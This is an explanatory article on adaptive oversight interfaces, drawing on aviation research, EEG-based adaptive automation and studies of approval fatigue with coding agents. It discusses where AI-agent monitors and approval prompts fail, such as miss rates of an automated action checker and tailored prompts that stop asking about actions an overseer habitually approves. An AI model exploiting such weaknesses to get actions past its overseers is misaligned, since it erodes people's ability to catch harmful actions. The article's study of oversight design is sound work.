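# Adaptive oversight interfaces and the risk of tailoring to each overseer's blind spots

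## What is an adaptive oversight interface, and why build one?

An adaptive oversight interface is a monitoring screen, or a set of alerts and approval prompts, that changes what it shows, prompts for or automates based on the user's state or habits. The user, or overseer, monitors an automated system and can question, stop or overrule it. Much of the early research concerned aircraft and process plants, but the idea now extends to the oversight of drones, robots and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out many steps of a task by themselves).

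*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes a highlighting system for one person watching four delivery drones on a dashboard. The system has so far been tried only on simulated users. Each drone has eight readings, such as speed, battery level and whether the rotors work, so the dashboard shows 32 values. If a rotor fails on one drone while strong wind hits another, the software might highlight both readings, or only the rotor if the overseer has already looked at the wind speed. The overseer may start ignoring the alarms if the software highlights every critical event, but a failed rotor can go unnoticed if it highlights too few. Similarly, when a coding agent edits files and runs commands, something has to determine which actions go ahead silently and which wait for the programmer's approval.

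Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and less severe, and they warn that poor design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of this sort for high-risk systems. The interface affects both monitoring and intervention because it largely determines what the overseer can notice and how they can intervene.

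### Static, adaptable and adaptive automation

Automated systems differ in who can change the division of work between person and machine. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army, calls automation static when that division stays fixed. A pilot can switch a static autopilot on or off, but while on, it does the same share of the flying whatever the pilot's condition. Adaptable automation lets the pilot set the share, handing over more in a difficult phase of the flight and taking it back later. With adaptive automation, the system changes the share during use, for instance by taking on tasks when sensors suggest the pilot has too much to do and returning some when the pilot has too little.

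The same categories apply to approval prompts. A coding agent that asks before every command is static. One that lets the programmer list commands that need no approval is adaptable, and one that uses events or past answers to determine when to ask is adaptive.

Adaptable automation keeps the person in charge, but Vogl and colleagues point out that adjusting it gives another task to a pilot who may already have too many. Adaptive automation removes that task, but the pilot gives up some control. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that nobody knew how confused operators would be by display changes they had not made themselves. She added that people need time to switch between activities such as monitoring and controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

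### What an interface can adapt to

Some interfaces adapt to the situation. For example, a control room display can show one set of data during start-up and another during routine running. This is the least personal kind of adaptation because every overseer sees the same change, but it can still cause harm. Bainbridge warned that a display ideal for normal conditions may hide the first signs of abnormal ones.

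Others adapt to the overseer's momentary state, such as being overloaded, bored or unaware of a new reading. A trigger is the measurement or event that makes an adaptive system change. Vogl and colleagues list heart rhythm, brain activity and eye movements among the possible triggers. A simpler trigger is the number of waiting tasks. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the person was steering by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. Klößner and colleagues call their drone highlighting personalized, but it also belongs in this group because it mainly follows which readings the simulated user has looked at recently.

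An interface can also adapt to an overseer's lasting habits or characteristics, such as what they usually approve, overlook or look at first, and only this kind of adaptation is tailoring. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses one developer's past answers to adjust how often it asks for approval. Five approvals on a utility file make the agent less likely to ask about that part of the code in later sessions, and three denials on a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask about that one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to personal data, using a language model to predict which data a given user would let an agent share. A modest form is already in commercial use in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Masaoka's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes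 a built-in command that scans a user's past sessions and suggests which commands to allow without approval.

Tailoring has consequences that other kinds of adaptation mostly lack. A wrong guess about a pilot's workload causes harm for a few minutes, whereas a wrong entry in a stored profile can affect every later session. Two overseers may also see different screens for the same event. Bainbridge also objected to displays fitted to a person's overall skill level. The same person handles the same task by reflex at one moment and by careful reasoning at another, depending on how uncertain things are, so a display fixed to "expert" or "novice" could confuse more than it helps. Researchers on AI oversight have not settled the matter. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a seminar of specialists at Dagstuhl in Germany, lists personalization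 among the features oversight tools should offer, but names personalization versus generalization as an open technical problem.

### Hits, false alarms and blind spots

To know whether adaptation helps, we need to measure how well an overseer catches problems. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the overseer flags. Neither rate is much use alone, because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate without separating real problems from harmless items.

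Automated checkers face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that screens an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 from real sessions and wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check of the actions the filter stopped cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

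Overall rates can hide a great deal. Suppose two overseers each review the same 1,000 agent actions, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of action | Number | Flagged by overseer A | Flagged by overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Attempts to read passwords or keys | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Harmless actions | 900 | 45 | 45 |

Overseers A and B each flag 76 of the 100 harmful actions and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so each has a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These totals don't show that A catches 20% of the attempts to read passwords or keys, while B catches 80%. If other competent overseers do about as well as B, then A has a blind spot, which is a kind of problem that an overseer misses much more often than competent colleagues do.

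The comparison with colleagues is essential because a problem that everybody misses is a hard problem rather than one overseer's blind spot. Sample size matters too. With 4 hits out of 20, A's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Even the top of that range is far below B's result, but confirming a smaller gap would take many more known cases, and truly dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. Dividing the record into too many categories is also risky, because every overseer will do badly on some of them by chance.

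### Why a fixed interface falls short

Bainbridge's paper on process plants and flight decks remains the usual starting point for the case against leaving people to watch automation unaided. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who chiefly monitors the machine and takes over when it fails. Automation then erodes the abilities that both jobs require. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may be inexperienced by the time the plant needs manual control. Knowledge of how the process behaves also becomes harder to recall when nobody uses it. This loss of ability after automation has taken over the practice is now called deskilling. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

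An operator also needs situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to come next. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but someone has to notice when they fail. People often miss these failures when the automation has worked well for a long time, because they check it less. Psychologists call this reduced checking complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010),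 a review of experiments, it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, as when a doctor adopts a program's diagnosis without examining the scan.

Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, so adding alarms is not the answer. Making the job as light as possible doesn't work either. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to what the person can give, and both too much and too little cause problems. Vogl and colleagues describe demands that exceed a pilot's capacity in a complex aircraft, and also boredom and poorer performance when automation leaves too little to do. To explain the effect of too little work, Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation*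 that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. Bainbridge cites two early results that fit this pattern. People controlled a single process variable better by hand, but they did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator.

If the right amount of help depends on the overseer's workload, any fixed setting will be wrong part of the time, which is the basic reason for adapting. But a machine may not be able to detect the right moment to adapt, and easier displays may not be better in the long run. Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn much about a process if the screen presented it so well that they never had to think about it. The most convenient display might therefore leave them poorly prepared for unfamiliar events.

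### Approval fatigue

The older problem has taken a new form with AI agents. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted nearly all of these requests, and Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a short setup script. The command looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. When a session produces hundreds of such requests, some users switch to a mode that allows everything.

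Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explicitly connect this to Bainbridge. They argue that users must get a task done and supervise the agent doing it at the same time, while plans, commands and reasoning appear faster than anyone can read them. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, but developers have reported a similar burden in a survey. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Although 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

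Vendors have begun to remove approval prompts. Since August 2026, an automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The check lets safe actions proceed, blocks risky ones, and returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Overseers will see fewer requests, so it matters more which ones reach them.

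### Why tailor, and what could go wrong

The argument for adapting an interface to the person, as well as to the situation and the moment, is that people oversee differently. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they give agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Neither explains the remaining 70.3%, part of which may reflect individuals who are strict about one activity and relaxed about another, a pattern that a single personal setting from "cautious" to "trusting" would miss.

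Smaller studies also find that people direct their attention differently. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded, concentrated on borderline cases, or picked tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. *Attune* (2026), a study of people supervising several robots, found some gaze patterns that participants shared and others that varied between people and scenarios. None of this establishes that individuals have stable blind spots. Wu and colleagues measured what developers say they delegate, not what they fail to catch, and a habit of looking in one place first may do no harm. But the differences are large enough to make designers want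 a tool that fits its user.

Whether they should build one depends on two questions. The first is whether tailoring makes oversight uneven. If the interface highlights a dangerous action for one overseer but doesn't prompt another about the same action, safety depends on who is on duty. But overseers A and B in the table already perform unevenly on the same screen, so the fair comparison is between a tailored interface and a common one. Tailoring could narrow the gap between them by giving A extra help with passwords and keys, or widen it by giving A fewer prompts about the things A tends to approve.

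The other question is whether the tool corrects a blind spot, so that fewer such problems get through, or accommodates it, which leaves the misses unchanged or makes them worse. Overseer A let through 16 of 20 attempts to read passwords or keys. Software that learns only from A's approvals would naturally stop asking about such attempts, because A rarely objects to them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The log shows the same approval whether A had checked the action, was too tired to check it, or did not know what to look for.

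## How does an adaptive system decide when to change?

Software can adapt to signals besides an approval log, and aviation researchers had described most of them by the early 1990s. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) set out four methods in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy. A system can respond to critical events, to the pilot's workload (usually judged from performance), to physiological signals such as brain activity, or to the predictions of a model of the pilot. They added that designers could combine these methods, and later authors count such hybrids as a fifth. Adaptable systems also change when the person asks.

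*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) classifies triggers, which determine when a system changes, separately from the changes themselves. A trigger can come from the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, or the time and place. The system can change who does a task, when the task is done, how the person and the machine communicate, or what information appears. One trigger can set off several changes. For example, when a message system for soldiers detects high workload, it sorts the messages itself, reorders them, and lets the soldier fetch them instead of interrupting.

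The distinction matters for oversight because the same mistaken trigger can do little harm or a lot, depending on how the system responds. Suppose a sensor wrongly indicates that someone watching a coding agent is overloaded. If the software delays a few requests, the overseer still decides on all of them. If it approves some commands itself or cuts details from the prompt, the overseer may never see a problem.

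### Events and requests

Critical events are the simplest trigger. The designer or commander lists events in advance and specifies the change that each one causes. In one of Parasuraman and colleagues' examples, an aircraft takes over all its own defensive measures when a particular kind of weapon delivery begins. They also describe Aegis, a warship combat system in which the commander sets the rules for the current situation. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but a person still presses the fire button. In another, the system defends the ship without waiting for a person to act. The rule set is deliberately small so that the commander can understand its consequences.

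Claude Code also uses an event trigger when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they give an exhausted overseer and a fresh one the same help at the same moment. They also miss any dangerous event that nobody listed, and several rules may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

An adaptive system can change when the overseer asks it to. This uses information that no sensor can supply, since people can often tell that they are struggling. However, de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, expect that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the extra job of asking. In the second experiment in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, students could press the space bar to automate a joystick task for ten seconds. They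 did use the key, but rated their workload higher than others who received the same relief without asking. Overseers also can't ask for help with a blind spot they don't know about.

### Measured performance

A performance trigger changes the automation when errors or response times cross a threshold. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) tested this with students running a fictional plant. The students kept two water reservoirs within limits, reset any of four gauges that read too high, and clicked on a bar whenever it turned red. In one version, the computer took over the gauges when a reservoir left its limits, the student made errors on more than 10% of gauge readings, or the student was slow to click on four display updates in a row.

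A response counted as slow if it took longer than the student's own average plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the student's times usually varied. A student who averaged 2,000 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 500 would have a threshold of 2,500. If every student had that same threshold, a careful student who normally took 2,600 milliseconds would often exceed it, while a fast student whose times doubled from 1,200 to 2,400 would not. Requiring four slow responses in a row reduces false alarms from chance variation. If response times followed a bell curve, about one in six would exceed the threshold in ordinary work, but four independent responses in a row would all exceed it only about once in 1,600 tries.

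A threshold calibrated to a person's own average detects departures from that average, so it cannot detect a steady weakness, such as the one overseer A has with passwords and keys.

A performance trigger also needs a known right answer. Montgomery's computer had one because it generated the gauge readings, so it could count every miss. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that real settings often lack this "ground truth". When an overseer approves an agent's command, nobody may learn for weeks, or ever, whether the approval was a mistake. Response time is still easy to measure, but a quick approval can come from expertise or from carelessness. Many laboratory studies instead add an artificial second task and score that, which de Greef and Arciszewski consider unworkable in real operations.

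Their own naval system offers a partial substitute. The computer classifies every ship and aircraft independently and compares its conclusions with the crew's. This measures disagreement without requiring anyone to know who is right, but disagreement isn't the same as error. An overseer who rejects an incorrect classification by the computer will look like a poor performer, and a threat that both miss will not show up as a disagreement.

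### Flipping back and forth near a threshold

Adaptive systems can become unstable because each change affects the measurement that triggered it. When a person's performance slips, the computer takes over one of their tasks. With less to do, the person performs better, so the computer returns the task, and performance slips again. Random variation in performance near the threshold for a change can also make the system switch back and forth, even if the person's workload is constant.

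Rapid switching makes it hard to keep track of whether the person or the computer is in control. Montgomery counted how often students responded to the gauges while the computer was in charge of them, a mistake known as a mode error. When students controlled all the switching, these errors occurred on 1.4% of display updates under automation. The rate was 6.1% when the computer took the gauges and the student decided when to take them back, and 9.4% when the computer switched in both directions. Montgomery doubted that frequent switching was the whole explanation, because the students also had no part in the computer's changes and were only told about them.

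A second experiment tried two remedies. In the first, the computer waited to switch until performance had kept declining past the threshold for two consecutive updates. This raised the average score from 1,377 points with immediate switching to 1,577, with some evidence of fewer mode errors, but the share of gauge problems caught fell from 93.1% to 91.5%. In the second, the computer signaled that a change was due and let the student make it, which led to fewer mode errors than letting the computer take the gauges by itself.

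Another standard engineering remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching on and off. A system might add help when a workload score passes 80 and withdraw it only when the score falls below 60, so small movements around either number don't repeatedly switch the help on and off. Feigh and colleagues note that earlier research on adaptive systems focused more on when to start an adaptation than on how long it should last or when it should end. They connect this gap to aviation accidents in which an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly.

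### Reading engagement from brain waves

Performance is a poor guide to a person's mental state when they have little to do. Someone watching a system that is working normally may press no button for half an hour, whether alert or daydreaming. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the main advantage of physiological measures was that they supply data continuously without requiring any visible response.

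The method that researchers have documented most fully comes from NASA, where Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) built a control loop around the electroencephalogram, or EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each. The loop uses theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta activity tends to increase as people become more aroused, while theta and alpha tend to be stronger when they are less so. The engagement index combines the three:

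**engagement index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)**

Multiplying by 20 only puts the result on a convenient scale. Suppose beta makes up 15% of the signal's total power, and alpha and theta 30% each. The index is then 20 × 15 / 60, or 5. If beta rises to 20% while alpha and theta fall to 25% each, the index becomes 20 × 20 / 50, or 8. Bailey and colleagues give its usual range as 2 to 20.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, used the index to control a simple tracking task, in which a participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a central cross. The software proceeded as follows:

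1. It recorded the participant's brain activity at rest and took the average index as a personal baseline.
2. During the task, it averaged the index over the previous 20 seconds.
3. Every two seconds it moved this window forward and calculated a new average, ignoring stretches in which the voltage was high enough to suggest interference.
4. If the average was above the baseline, the computer did the tracking. If it was below, the participant did.

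The long window smooths out brief fluctuations but delays the response. If a participant with a baseline of 6 jumped from a steady 5 to a steady 8, the average would still be 5.9 after six seconds and would first exceed the baseline after eight.

The system treats a high index as a sign of heavy demand, which automation can relieve, so it takes work away from people who are engaged. It treats a low index as a sign that the person is drifting off and needs something to do, so it gives them more work. Like a thermostat, the loop opposes any movement away from the chosen level, which engineers call negative feedback.

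To test whether the index follows engagement, the researchers reversed the rule under positive feedback, so a rising index gave the participant the task and a falling one took it away. If the index does follow engagement, negative feedback should produce frequent, regular switching, because tracking by hand raises the index and handing over the task lowers it. Positive feedback should produce longer and more irregular periods in each mode, because each mode sustains itself. Pope and colleagues chose their formula from several candidates because it showed this contrast most clearly. They had tested only six people, but Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, found the same pattern with 36. Of the three formulas Freeman compared, only Pope's consistently produced more switches under negative feedback.

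In Prinzel and colleagues' experiment, the tracking task switched between the person and the automation about 69 times in 16 minutes under negative feedback, or once every 14 seconds, and 51 times under positive feedback. A person can pick up a joystick task that quickly, but someone reviewing an agent's changes to a program may need minutes to understand what the agent is doing. A feedback loop for oversight would need to switch much less often, or change something less disruptive than who does the work.

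### Choosing the baseline

The first NASA systems switched according to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level. Prinzel and colleagues point out that such a system takes the task away from a drowsy participant whose index rises slightly, even though the participant is still drowsy. Comparing the index with a personal baseline avoids that mistake. The evidence on which rule works better is mixed. Prinzel and colleagues report an earlier study in which the baseline method improved performance and moderated workload better, while Montgomery cites one by Freeman and others in which people tracked better under the rising-or-falling rule.

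A baseline also depends on what the person was doing when the researchers recorded it. Prinzel and colleagues' participants sat quietly, whereas Bailey and colleagues averaged the index over 20 minutes of practice on the actual tasks. A practice baseline seems more sensible for oversight because it shows whether the person is unusually engaged for this job, rather than compared with being at rest.

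More sophisticated systems replace the single index with machine-learning models that classify workload from several signals, but these need calibration too. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that models averaged 85.6% accuracy when tested on the people who had supplied their training data and 80.3% when tested on new people. The two averages come from different sets of studies (44 and 13), so the gap is only a rough guide. Accuracy can drop more when the task changes. One model in the review was right 95% of the time within a single level of difficulty but only 54% of the time on a different task.

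Even 80% accuracy may be too low to act on. Suppose an overseer is overloaded in 100 of 1,000 readings, and the model is right 80% of the time whether or not the person is overloaded. It will flag 80 of those 100 readings, but also 180 of the other 900, so more than two-thirds of its interventions will be unnecessary.

Physiological triggers also have weaknesses that better calibration cannot fix. De Greef and Arciszewski note that the body reacts after workload has risen, and that people can work very hard and still perform well. The signal also does not show what the person is attending to. An overseer absorbed in the wrong drone may have the same engagement index as one watching the drone with the failed rotor.

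### Separating good timing from frequent change

If people do better with an adaptive system than with a static one, the system may have changed at the right times, or people may simply have benefited from regular changes between working and resting. The second explanation is plausible. Prinzel and colleagues describe an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which control alternated on a fixed schedule, without anyone measuring the pilots' state. The six pilots tracked better when it alternated every 15 seconds than when it alternated every 30 or 60 seconds.

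A yoked control group separates the two explanations. Each participant in this group gets an exact replay of the schedule of changes from a paired participant in the adaptive group. The amount of automation is therefore the same, but its timing has no connection to the yoked participant's own state. Prinzel and colleagues had 12 people in the adaptive group, 12 in the yoked group, and 12 in a random group, whose schedules had a similar number of changes at random times. Average tracking error was 8.55 in the adaptive group, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. The adaptive group also reported a lower workload than either of the others.

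So timing mattered in that experiment, although the groups were small and the task was far simpler than overseeing an AI system. When Bailey and colleagues gave students several tasks at once, the adaptive and yoked groups did not differ significantly in performance, so the benefit may not extend far beyond simple tracking.

Researchers could use the same design to test tailoring by showing one overseer the alerts that software had selected for another, keeping their number and timing the same. If that overseer caught just as many problems as with their own alerts, the benefit would have come from the alerts themselves, not from tailoring them.

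### Models and hybrids

All the measurements described so far detect a difficulty after it has begun, but a model can predict one. The model uses the tasks at hand and the person's actions, and the system adapts when the model predicts overload or infers that the person is pursuing a goal the system can help with. Feigh and colleagues mention SEDAR, a roof design program that inferred a designer's current task from the objects chosen in its menus and adjusted its comments to match.

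Parasuraman and colleagues discuss a model by Walden and Rouse that treats the pilot as a single server and events that need attention as customers in a queue. Flying the aircraft can interrupt the handling of any event. Suppose alerts follow the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and handling times. If an alert arrives every 30 seconds on average and takes an average of 20 seconds to handle, the average wait is 40 seconds. If alerts start arriving every 22 seconds, the average wait rises to 200 seconds. Prediction is useful because a modest increase in traffic can signal serious trouble before the overseer has made any mistake.

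The prediction is only as good as the assumptions behind it. With approval fatigue, for example, people who face a long queue of requests may stop reading them properly. Each request then takes less time and the queue shrinks, so a model that counts only waiting requests would miss the problem. Assumptions can also fail in military settings because, as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, an opponent will deliberately do things that the model's designers did not expect.

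Hybrids combine methods so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. De Greef and Arciszewski's naval design estimates the crew's load from the number and complexity of nearby ships and aircraft, and combines this with measures of the crew's performance. When the load is too high, the computer takes over some of the routine work. A separate event trigger makes the system step in if an unidentified aircraft comes within a critical range, even when the crew isn't overloaded, because they may have been looking elsewhere.

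A system that combines several signals will intervene often if any one of them can trigger it, but may intervene too late if it waits for all of them. In Montgomery's first experiment, the computer controlled the gauges for an average of 28 display updates when only the reservoirs could trigger automation, and 55 when gauge errors and slow clicks could trigger it too. The broader trigger caught more of the gauge problems, but mostly because the computer was doing more of the work.

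### How often researchers test the whole loop

An adaptive system must detect workload and then act on it while someone works. Acting on it can change the person's behavior and the measurements. Das and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 2015 to mid-2025 that applied machine learning to workload. Only seven of them, or 9.3%, tested a real-time adaptive system with people. Another 64 proposed some adaptation without testing it, and four proposed none. The review excludes systems without machine learning, such as NASA's original loop, so seven is not the total number of tests of adaptive systems.

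The seven include a virtual-reality cockpit that chose visual, spoken or text cues based on blood-oxygen signals from the pilot's brain. The eight licensed pilots who tested it spent longer at the intended workload and completed more of their tasks than under the comparison conditions. In a driving simulator with 24 people, a system that adjusted its steering assistance based partly on drivers' gaze reduced their workload and improved their lane-keeping. An EEG-based system for drivers kept workload near a moderate level but improved performance only modestly. None of these examples shows that people caught more of an AI system's mistakes.

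It is also unclear what the models in the review learned to detect. In 28% of the studies, the researchers defined workload by people's own ratings, typically given after the task. In 55%, they used objective labels, such as the difficulty setting or performance scores. A model trained on difficulty settings may learn to detect the harder version of a task without detecting when a person is close to missing something.

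Each trigger therefore gives a tool a different and incomplete picture of the overseer:

| Trigger | What it can reveal about a person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Nothing directly, since the rule responds to the situation | Fatigue, skill, and whether the person has already noticed the event |
| Own request | When the person feels in need of help | Overload that the person is too busy to report, and blind spots unknown to the person |
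| Measured performance | Slowing, errors and, with enough known cases, the kinds of problem the person misses | Whether a decision was right when nobody knows the answer |
| Physiological signal | Changes in arousal or effort, even when the person does nothing visible | What the person is attending to, and whether the judgment is sound |
| Model of the person | Likely goals, and overload that may be about to occur | Behavior that breaks the model's assumptions, such as approving without reading |
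| Hybrid | Patterns that one signal alone would leave ambiguous | Anything that all its signals miss |

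## Does adaptation reduce workload and keep the overseer aware?

An adaptive system should reduce a busy overseer's workload without letting them lose track of what is happening. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested for both effects in people supervising a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle. They reported that adaptive help worked better than the same help given on a fixed schedule. This task is closer to overseeing AI than most laboratory tasks are, but the main result is hard to explain.

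### Supervising a drone and a ground vehicle

Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 each completed 12 five-minute missions. They had four tasks to do at once:

- identify 20 targets found by the drone, with six seconds for each
- decide whether the ground vehicle should continue or take another route when it stopped
- acknowledge radio messages that used their own call sign
- press the space bar whenever an icon moved on a map

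Eight icons moved in each mission, four in each half. The moves were easy to miss. In a preliminary experiment without automation, 16 other people noticed only 13% of the moves that coincided with a flashing status bar and 35% of the rest.

The aid was a program that took over identifying the drone's targets. In the manual condition, participants never had it. In the static condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the four map changes so far. Once on, it stayed on until the end. The radio task was easier in half of the missions and harder in the other half.

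The first two rows below cover the second half of each mission. The workload rating, which participants gave at the end, covers the whole mission.

| Measure | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one between static and adaptive aid on the awareness questions. The clearest finding is that the aid helped people with tasks it did not perform. When the software identified targets, people noticed more changes on the map and acknowledged more radio calls.

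The extra benefit of adaptive aid over static aid is less certain, partly because the paper gives two figures for its size. It reports a 54% improvement in noticing map changes in one place and 34% in another. The averages, 57.8% with adaptive aid and 42.9% with static aid, support the lower figure, since the difference of 14.9 percentage points is an improvement of about 35%.

### What can explain the adaptive advantage?

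When the radio task was harder, every participant fell below the threshold in every adaptive mission, so the aid always came on at the halfway point. When the radio task was easier, the aid stayed off in only 4 of 32 adaptive missions. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants got the same help at the same time as in the static condition.

The other four missions cannot account for the difference. Even if those participants had noticed every later change, they would have raised the adaptive average by less than 4 points. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same statistical results when they excluded the people who received no aid. The static condition was almost a yoked control, so if the benefit of adapting comes from good timing, the two conditions should have produced nearly the same scores.

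Something else must explain most of the gap. Participants may have realized that the aid came on when they were missing map changes, and taken it as a warning to watch the map. That would be a benefit, but it would come from feedback, which a static system could also give. Greater effort throughout the mission is a less likely explanation, because the three conditions did not differ significantly before the aid came on. The missions used for the adaptive condition may also have been slightly easier, or the gap may be partly due to chance, since the sample was small.

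The researchers counted how many map changes people reported by pressing the space bar, but did not say how often people pressed it when nothing had changed. Without that false alarm rate, we can't tell whether people with the aid noticed more changes or were just quicker to press.

The awareness questions needed only a yes or no, so guessing should give about 50%. Participants in the manual condition scored 29.7%, probably because they were busy and left many questions unanswered. If so, the score partly measures whether they had time to reply. Scores also varied for reasons unrelated to the aid. People in the preliminary experiment, who had no aid either, answered 67% correctly over whole missions. The manual condition could not have reached 67% even with a perfect score in the first half.

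### Did the aid bring weaker overseers up to the level of stronger ones?

The first time participants did the adaptive condition with the easier radio task, 13 got the aid. The other three did not, because they had noticed more changes in the first half. In the second half, the two groups did about equally well. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that adaptive aid evens out performance by helping only those who need it. If so, that would be encouraging for tailoring, which is attractive partly because it could close gaps between overseers.

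However, a gap like this can close without any aid. Suppose all 16 people had the same ability and a 22.6% chance of noticing any map change. By luck alone, three or four of them would notice at least two of the first four. This group would average about 55% in the first half, and everyone else about 13%. In the second half, both groups' expected score would be 22.6%. This is called regression to the mean. People selected for an unusually good or bad result tend to be closer to average the next time, because part of the first result was luck.

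Four observations were too few to separate strong overseers from weak ones, and the experiment gives direct evidence of this. Three of the 16 people noticed enough changes the first time to go without the aid. When the same 16 repeated the same condition, only one did, so at least two of the original three must have failed the second time.

The finding that the aid helps still stands, because static aid also raised scores without selecting anyone. But the closing gap is poor evidence of leveling. Dividing the manual missions by the same rule would have shown how far the gap closed without aid. Giving the aid to a random half of the people below the threshold would have been a better test. A tool that profiles overseers from a handful of decisions has the same problem, because many of the weaknesses it finds will seem to improve whatever the tool does.

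A trigger based on physiology has the same problem. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, tailored the trigger to each person. Participants first watched a map for changes, then did this while also looking for threats in a video feed. The software found which of a person's heart, brain and eye measures responded to the harder task and built a workload index from those alone. If the index crossed a threshold in the first ten minutes of a 15-minute mission, a robot teammate began to beep at every map change. Otherwise, the beeping began at the ten-minute mark.

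Performance improved more among people who triggered the aid, a beep, than among those who had it imposed. But the trigger determined who was in each group. The people who triggered the beep were under more strain, so they may have had more room to improve, and they also started hearing it at a different point in the mission. A fairer comparison would take equally strained people and give some the beep when strain triggers it and others at an unrelated time.

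### Pooling the experiments

Combining many small experiments could give a more reliable answer, though there are few in aviation. For their literature review, Vogl and colleagues retrieved 2,555 records from 2014 to 2023 and read 133 articles in full, but only 13 of those had used adaptive automation. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) searched industrial and military fields and combined 35 studies published since 2000.

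Johnson reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size. A positive g means adaptive automation did better.

| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Described only as wider |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
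| Safety, including situation awareness | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

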